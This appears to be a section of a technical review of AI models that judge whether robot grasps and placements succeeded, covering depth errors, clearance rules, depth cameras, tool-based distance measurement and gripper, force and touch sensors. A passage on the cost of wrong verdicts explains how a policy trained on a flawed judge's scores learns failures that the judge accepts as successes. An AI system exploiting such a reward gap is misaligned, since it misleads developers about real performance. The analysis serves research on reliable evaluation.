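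If the outlines overlap, the picture alone can't show whether the objects touch, so the judge usually needs a second view. The frames must also include the moment when the objects were closest. If the glass has moved or fallen over, the judge can infer that something hit it, but a light touch may leave no trace.

Sometimes the judge has to decide in advance whether a gap is wide enough for the gripper. Comparing their widths in the image is unreliable when they are at different distances from the camera. For example, an 80 mm gripper one metre from the camera spans 44 pixels, while a 75 mm gap between two cups 90 cm from the camera spans 46. The gripper appears to fit, but it would hit a cup.

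There is little direct evidence on how well models judge clearances. Neither Guardian nor the collections by Zeng and colleagues and Ye and colleagues have a separate category for these judgments. Ye and colleagues discarded simulated attempts in which the arm unexpectedly hit its surroundings, so that each failure would have only its intended cause. The prompt in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* does include a question about whether the gripper hit another object on its way to the target. Comparing the answers with the simulator's record of contacts would directly test one kind of clearance judgment.

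### A worked example of a clearance rule

Suppose the rule requires a gap of at least 20 mm, and the judge estimates the gap with an error that follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the true gap is g millimetres, the chance that the judge passes the attempt is

1 − Φ((20 − g)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. The table shows this chance for two values of σ.

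| True gap | σ = 50 mm | σ = 5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 34% | 0.003% |
| 10 mm | 42% | 2% |
| 20 mm | 50% | 50% |
| 40 mm | 66% | 99.997% |

When the arm is touching the glass, the judge with the larger error (σ = 50 mm) still passes the attempt about a third of the time, while the judge with the smaller error almost never does. The larger-error judge's verdict is also very weak evidence, because an attempt with a safe gap of 40 mm is only about twice as likely to pass as one with no gap.

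A stricter threshold would reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. To pass no more than 1% of attempts with a true gap of zero, the judge with σ = 50 mm would need a threshold of at least 116 mm on the estimated gap. It would then reject 63% of attempts with a true gap of 100 mm. If the threshold stays at 20 mm, σ must be 8.6 mm or less to meet the same 1% limit.

Averaging estimates from several frames probably won't correct the error, because a model that places the glass too far away in one frame is likely to do so in every frame. Averaging 34 frames would reduce a standard deviation of 50 mm to 8.6 mm only if the errors were independent.

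The assumption that errors average zero also matters, because a judge with σ = 5 mm that overestimates gaps by an average of 15 mm would pass 16% of the attempts in which the arm touches the glass.

These numbers are only an illustration, and no study cited here has measured σ for a judge's clearance verdicts. Judges may not even estimate gaps in millimetres. If Sonnet's depth errors were normally distributed with a median size of 97 mm, their standard deviation would be about 144 mm. For a gap along the line of sight, the errors for the two surfaces would need a correlation of about 0.94 to reduce σ to 50 mm. Errors for neighbouring objects could be that strongly correlated, but nobody has checked.

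### Is poor depth perception the cause?

Poor depth estimation may explain why models accept failed grasps and placements. Many failures that look like successes differ from them mainly along the line of sight, and general-purpose models estimate depth poorly. But this explanation is an inference, because the studies of failed attempts don't measure both a model's depth error and its verdict on the same attempt.

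Guardian's results give some support to the idea that a single camera can leave failures hidden or ambiguous. Across the test sets, accuracy on completed steps was 0.72 with one view and 0.83 with several. When Pacaud and colleagues tiled the same views into one picture, accuracy was only 0.74, evidently because lost detail or clutter cancelled most of the benefit.

Pacaud and colleagues also examined where Guardian's errors began. For 100 samples from each of three collections of real attempts, a person compared the model's written reasoning with the pictures. In 68–93% of the wrong verdicts, depending on the collection, the first mistake was an inaccurate description of a picture. In the rest, the model described the pictures correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. These percentages come from few cases, because a model that is about 80% accurate makes only about 20 errors in 100 samples.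 They still suggest that Guardian's main difficulty is seeing what happened, although a wrong description can concern an object's identity or the state of the gripper as easily as an object's depth.

Experiments by Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that depth is not the whole explanation. They showed models two frames from simulated kitchen tasks and asked which showed more progress. Across eight tasks, Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on successful and failed attempts by the policy it was meant to judge, and it was right 93.6% of the time. Both models received two ordinary images and a task description, so the images must usually have contained enough evidence.

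The training used no depth measurements, only recordings of attempts labeled by whether each had succeeded. Without the failed attempts, accuracy on pairs that compared a failure with a success fell by 26%. One plausible explanation is that general-purpose models were trained on few robot failures and haven't learned which small differences matter.

The trained model may have learned patterns specific to one policy, such as a tendency to fail after approaching from a certain side, without getting better at recognising contact. Some pairs also came from early in two attempts that had started from the same state, before any failure was visible, so Gemini's score may understate how well it would judge finished attempts.

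Ye and colleagues' simulated failures would allow a better test. Some come from moving the gripper's target by a known, recorded amount, and the collection includes several camera viewpoints. A researcher could compare how often judges miss offsets of the same size along the line of sight and across the picture. If judges missed mainly the offsets along the line of sight, that would suggest that depth was the problem. If they missed both equally often, a habit of assuming success or a lack of experience with failures would be the better explanation. The test would have to leave out pairs in which the offset is too small to see, since no judge could get those right.

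### What a wrong verdict costs

False acceptances do the most damage when a policy trains on the verdicts. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a simulated task where a robot had to open the middle drawer. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened a different drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's true outcomes raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

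Luo and colleagues studied wrong objects rather than misjudged depth, but their explanation should apply to any failure that looks like success and scores well above the policy's other failures. In their model, training multiplies the frequency of each outcome by exp(r/β), where r is the judge's score and β limits how far the policy can move from its starting point, and then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%.

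Suppose a policy places the cube correctly in 15% of attempts, leaves it hovering in 15% and drops it in 70%. The judge scores both the correct placements and the hovering cubes at 0.9, and the dropped cubes at 0.1. Training with β = 0.4 then raises correct placements and hovering cubes to 38% each and lowers drops to 24%. A developer who looked only at the success rate would think the training was going well.

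The toy monkey task shows how much the results of training can depend on the judge, although it doesn't isolate the effect of hovering. Lee and colleagues' robot started with a success rate of 5%. After training on human rewards, it succeeded in 75% of 20 attempts, compared with 50% after training on RoboReward's scores and 10% after training on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's.

False rejections matter more when a robot uses the verdict to decide whether to try again, because a retry may disturb an object that was already placed correctly. Pacaud and colleagues tested this on three real tasks, with 60 attempts in total for each setup. The robot succeeded 34 times without a judge and 44 times with Guardian, but only 28 times with a general-purpose model that had no training on robot failures, which they attribute to that model's poor ability to tell success from failure. Both judges helped when people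 deliberately moved or swapped objects during the attempts, raising the number of successes from 9 to 25 with the general-purpose model and to 38 with Guardian.

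## Giving the judge measured depth and other sensor readings

A judge that can't tell from colour images whether an arm cleared a glass might do better with a measurement. Developers can supply one in three ways:

- a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour, or features computed from such an image
- a tool that measures something in the scene and returns a number
- readings from the robot itself, such as the gripper's opening, the force on the wrist and the positions of the joints.

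A depth camera or force sensor adds evidence that the colour images may lack. Software that estimates depth from those images adds no new view of the scene, but it may help a model use evidence it would otherwise misread.

### How accurate a depth camera is

Many depth cameras have two lenses side by side. A point at distance Z appears at slightly different places in the two images, and the shift between them, the *disparity*, is fB/Z pixels, where B is the *baseline*, or distance between the lenses. The camera's software finds the same point in both images and works back to Z. A small matching error therefore produces

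depth error = Z² × disparity error / (f × B).

With the example camera's focal length of 554 pixels, a 50 mm baseline and a matching error of 0.1 pixels, the depth error is 3.6 mm at one metre and 0.3 mm at 30 cm. On a surface with little visual detail, the matching error might be 0.5 pixels, which raises the depth error at one metre to 18 mm.

An error of 3.6 mm is small enough for grasping a 50 mm cube, which tolerates an error of about 25 mm. It is too large for a peg that has to be positioned to within a millimetre or two, so the camera would have to move closer. For a gap along the line of sight, independent errors of 3.6 mm at each surface combine to about 5 mm. In the earlier clearance example, a judge with that error almost never passed an arm that was touching the glass.

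A cube held 3 mm too high is a borderline case. From a camera looking down at 30 degrees, it is 6 mm nearer than the resting cube it could be mistaken for. A single depth reading with an error of 3.6 mm is weak evidence of that difference. Averaging readings over the cube's face would help only if the errors at different pixels were largely independent.

### Depth as an extra input

The model in *DepthEvidence* estimates depth from a colour image and the camera's lens settings, then uses the estimates to answer questions. It adds a depth head, similar to DepthVLM's, to Qwen3.5-4B. For each object in the question, the system summarises the predicted depths inside the object's bounding box and converts the summary into two tokens, which it attaches to the object's label. The language model receives these tokens after the image and the question.

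In training, small auxiliary networks have to recover each object's depth from its tokens, both before and after the language model combines those tokens with the rest of the prompt. This discourages the model from losing the depth measurement.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the paper's 1,503 questions about rooms and streets, excluding those that ask for the size of a depth gap. MetricAnything is a separate depth estimator.

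| Model | Depth of one object, within 25% | Comparing and ordering | Decisions with distance limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 48 | 49 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 8 | 48 | 46 |
| Qwen3.7-plus with MetricAnything | 75 | 49 | 61 |
| DepthEvidence without the extra tokens | 87 | 58 | 77 |
| DepthEvidence | 87 | 63 | 85 |

The extra tokens barely changed how often the model got a single depth right, but they improved its decisions. Most of that gain depended on the auxiliary training. When the model was trained on only the final answers, its score for decisions with distance limits stayed at 77%.

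Pasting depth values into a judge's prompt may make some of its judgments worse. With MetricAnything, Qwen3.7-plus became far better at stating depths, but its overall score for comparing and ordering objects hardly changed. It ordered objects correctly more often (45%, up from 38%) but did worse at comparing two objects (31%, down from 58%).

Even DepthEvidence had difficulty estimating the difference in depth between two objects. Its answer was within 25% of the true difference in 58% of cases, and in 40% when it first had to work out which object the question meant. The model also learns to answer "ambiguous" when the closest object isn't closer by the margin that the question requires, which would be useful in a judge.

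No study cited here compares the same robot judge with and without measured depth. The closest evidence comes from systems that control robots. *Spatial-UMI-Dream* (2026) reports that adding depth raised a policy's average success on six real tasks from 80.8% to 85.0%, and that the colour-only version missed grasps in simulation. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), agents with depth scored 17.3 points higher on average than those without it. On a toast-making task, the colour-only agent pressed the toaster's lever at a fixed height instead of a measured one, and 36 of its 45 attempts failed at that step.

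Some of these gains come from something other than geometry. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) describes a control in which the policy received a depth image with the same value at every pixel. On a cube-stacking task, this constant image raised success by 9.1 points over colour alone, and perfect depth added only another 7.9. A test of a judge would need the same control, because otherwise the effect of a change in the network or prompt could be mistaken for a benefit of depth.

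### A tool that returns a distance

*Seeing Is Not Measuring* leaves the model unchanged and gives it tools to call. To find the distance between a television and a picture on the wall, the system proceeds as follows:

1. It selects the video frame that shows each object best.
2. A detector returns a 3D box around the television, with a centre, an orientation and three side lengths, all relative to the camera that took that frame.
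3. Another tool moves the box into a frame of reference shared by the whole room. If the camera has rotation R and position t, a box centre c becomes Rc + t. The size of the box stays the same.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 for the picture, which the camera may have seen from another place.
5. A solver calculates the distance between the two surfaces, and the model reports it.

The model, Qwen3.5-4B, passes only the objects' names to the tools and does no arithmetic. If D is the distance between the centres, and p₁ and p₂ are how far each box reaches from its centre along the line joining them, the solver returns

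max(0, D − p₁ − p₂).

For the television and the picture, the solver returned 3.05 m, and the true distance was 3.20 m.

The table shows the results on 401 distance questions. The score is mean relative accuracy, as in Metric-Bench, but from 0 to 1.

| Source of the boxes | Score | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.46 | 0.94 m |
| OVMono3D | 0.26 | 1.56 m |
| Cube R-CNN | 0.32 | 1.25 m |
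| WildDet3D | 0.74 | 0.48 m |
| True boxes | 0.94 | 0.13 m |

When a fixed script called the tools instead of the model, the score was 0.97 with true boxes and still 0.74 with WildDet3D. The model therefore loses very little by operating the tools itself, and nearly all the remaining error comes from detecting the objects in 3D. With either of the two weaker detectors, the model would have scored higher by judging from the images alone.

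The comparison slightly favours the tools because the system used the objects' true positions to select the best frames, while the model without tools received all 16 frames and had to find the relevant ones. But giving the model geometry as text instead of tools did not help. Adding the camera's lens settings to the prompt lowered its score from 0.46 to 0.17.

A version that combined flat outlines with estimated depth had a median error of 0.99 m but an average error of 29.8 m, because at least one answer was off by more than 10 km. A judge's software should reject such an answer before the model uses it.

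The solver would also need changes for tabletop work. Even with true boxes, its distances were off by an average of 7.7 cm. If two 50 mm cubes have a 10 mm gap between their facing sides and one slides 25 mm along the gap, they are still 10 mm apart. But their centres are now 65 mm apart and each box reaches 32.7 mm along the line between them, so the solver returns zero. A box around an open gripper causes a similar error because it includes the empty space between the fingers, so a cube there would count as touched before the fingers had closed. A manipulation judge would need distances between measured surface points, or at least a separate box for each finger.

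Several recent systems in which a model controls a robot have tools that also report how reliable a measurement is. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), a tool for locating objects compares their positions across cameras. If only one camera shows the object, the tool labels its height as a guess. A similar tool in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) indicates whether a position in physical units is available. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the distance ahead of the gripper but warns that this may be the distance to a surface other than the target and doesn't guarantee clearance for the whole gripper. A judge could abstain when it receives such warnings.

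### What a depth camera can't measure

A depth camera measures only the surfaces in its view. If the gripper hides the cup's base, the depth image gives an accurate distance to the gripper but none to the base. In the bottle-opener recording, depth from the wrist camera would have given more precise measurements of the drawer's front but still would not have shown the placement.

Stereo depth cameras can also mismeasure transparent and shiny objects. Both lenses mostly see what is behind glass, and each lens sees the highlight on a metal can at a different place on the can. In a real task with a transparent drawer, *PointACT* (2026) reports that the depth camera produced noisy and incomplete *point clouds* (sets of measured 3D points). A policy that used only geometry did much worse on this task than one that combined the points with colour.

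Missing depth pixels may do more harm than slight noise. In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, sensor depth without missing pixels helped about as much as perfect depth. The judge's input should therefore mark which pixels are missing, because software that fills them in from their surroundings can create a surface where the camera measured none.

Depth images can also miss thin gaps, because stereo software often matches small patches instead of single pixels. A 10 mm gap between two cups one metre away is about 5.5 pixels wide, so a patch nine pixels wide centred on it includes the edges of both cups. The software may then give the gap the same distance as the cups, so that they appear as one continuous object in the depth image.

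Poor calibration produces errors that averaging can't remove. If one lens turns by 0.1 degrees towards or away from the other, the disparity is off by about one pixel, or 35 mm of depth at one metre. The measured positions of a cup and a plate at nearly the same distance shift together, so their relative position stays largely correct. The error matters more when the judge compares the plate's measured position with a gripper position calculated from the arm's joints. *Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action* (2026) describes a pick-and-place system that runs a short check for drift to decide whether it can reuse an earlier calibration.

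### Gripper and joint readings

The width of the gripper's opening is often the simplest evidence about a grasp. The gripper's own sensor measures it directly, even when the hand hides the fingers or the object between them is very thin. *ProbeAct* (2026) infers a missed grasp if the gripper closes to its minimum width, and a dropped object if the width suddenly falls to the minimum while the arm is moving. To catch misses that leave the fingers apart, it also checks whether the tracked object stays where it was when the arm rises.

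Gripper width alone can't show what is being held, and a thin cloth may leave the fingers almost closed. In reinforcement learning, a policy could also satisfy a width rule by stopping the fingers halfway. The stricter test in *AGM* (2026) confirms a grasp only if the arm rises 3 cm while the gripper still registers a load.

Joint positions can reveal a gap that no camera shows. Suppose the fingertips are 25 mm above the table when they grasp a cube resting on it, and 78 mm above the table when they are about to release the cube over a block 50 mm tall. The cube has risen 53 mm, so its base is 3 mm above the block. This works only if the cube hasn't slipped between the fingers, the block hasn't moved and the arm reports its height to within about a millimetre.

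*ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared the same general-purpose judge with and without sensor readings. In the simplest version, Gemini 3.1 Pro received one video frame per second, with or without a file of raw sensor values. The ProTracer method first uses the readings to find when the gripper starts or stops opening or closing, or the arm starts or stops moving, and selects frames around those moments. It then uses fixed rules to describe the movements in words, and the model judges the attempt from the frames and the descriptions.

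The table shows the percentage of correct answers on short recordings of real attempts. The last column gives how often the model placed the start of the failure within half a second of when it actually began.

| Input to Gemini 3.1 Pro | Success or failure | Type of failure | Start of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames only | 95.8 | 50 | 28 |
| Frames and raw readings | 98.2 | 60 | 48 |
| ProTracer | 99.3 | 73 | 71 |
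| ProTracer without readings | 98.2 | 57 | 31 |
| ProTracer without images | 90.3 | 15 | 24 |

The readings mainly showed when something went wrong. In one recording, the gripper opened too early, at 13.7 seconds, when the scene still looked normal. The resulting spill became visible only at 16.4 seconds.

The success-or-failure column leaves little room for improvement. The published percentages imply 406 failures and 49 successes, so a judge that always answered "failed" would score 89.2%. Giving the judge the raw readings corrected a net 11 of 455 verdicts. Without images, the judge got only five more verdicts right than it would have by always answering "failed", which suggests that gripper and arm readings can't replace a view of the objects.

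On 100 longer recordings, split more evenly between failures (57) and successes (43), raw readings raised Gemini's accuracy only from 67% to 68% and lowered that of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 from 88% to 83%. ProTracer reached 87% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so how a developer presents the readings seems to matter more than whether they are included. Dong and colleagues didn't repeat the test without readings on these recordings, so part of ProTracer's gain may come from its other changes to the prompt.

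### Force and touch

A force sensor in the wrist can help show whether a surface is carrying an object's weight. If the gripper holds a 100 g cube 3 mm above a plate, the sensor measures the cube's weight, about one newton. The reading drops when the plate supports the cube. The drop alone doesn't prove a good placement, because the cube may have landed on the rim or on a different plate.

Judges most need this evidence in assembly tasks. In FailBench, no model achieved a balanced accuracy above 0.60 on recordings of contact-heavy assembly, where guessing would score 0.50. Navasardyan and colleagues note that four of their sources include force or sound recordings, which none of the judges received. Researchers could therefore use existing data to run the missing comparison of the same judge with and without force readings.

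Results from robot control suggest that touch sensors could help a judge a great deal. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot in an insertion task and succeeded in 99% of 100 test setups with touch sensors and 31% without them. A judge might gain much less, because a robot also uses touch to correct its movements, while a judge only assesses the finished attempt.

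In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), a policy with touch and no wrist camera succeeded more often on three contact-heavy tasks than one with a wrist camera and no touch, and the difference was statistically significant on two. The benefit was smaller on placement tasks, and the test used one robot and one training run per setup. Touch can also make up for poor visibility. In *Visible Touch* (2026), a policy that missed a transparent tube tried again if it had touch readings but not if it had only images.

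Models can also misread touch. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) examines three cases in which the robot had to sort an object by weight. With vision alone, Astra loosened its grip, watched the object slip and correctly classed it as heavy. With touch added, it took weak readings to mean the object was light and got all three cases wrong.

Some judges already use touch readings. *TaRL* (2026) trains one to predict a progress score from the task instruction and maps of how a touch sensor's surface deforms. Such a judge can detect a firm grip that no camera shows, but touch alone can't show that the gripper is holding the wrong cup.

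### The case for colour images alone

A judge that needs only colour video can score existing recordings, including those from laboratories that never measured their cameras' positions. People now use these judges with colour video alone, which is why Navasardyan and colleagues tested them without other sensors. A judge that required depth couldn't have learned from the colour-only community videos that Chen used for RoboJev.

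Many verdicts also need no measurement. A colour image is enough to show that a drawer is still shut or that a bowl is empty, and when a model gets these wrong, adding a depth camera does not address the cause. Training on successes and failures, without any depth data, made Sudhakar and colleagues' model far better at comparing attempts. Extra inputs also introduce errors, as with the weaker 3D detectors and the misread touch signals.

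This argument is weakest for insertion, light contact and small gaps, where ordinary colour views may not contain the answer. It is also much stronger against depth than against gripper readings, because depth requires a suitable camera during recording, whereas Dong and colleagues note that large robot datasets routinely include gripper and arm readings. A developer could start by checking each colour-based verdict on a grasp against the gripper's recorded width and sending the attempt to a person when the two disagree.
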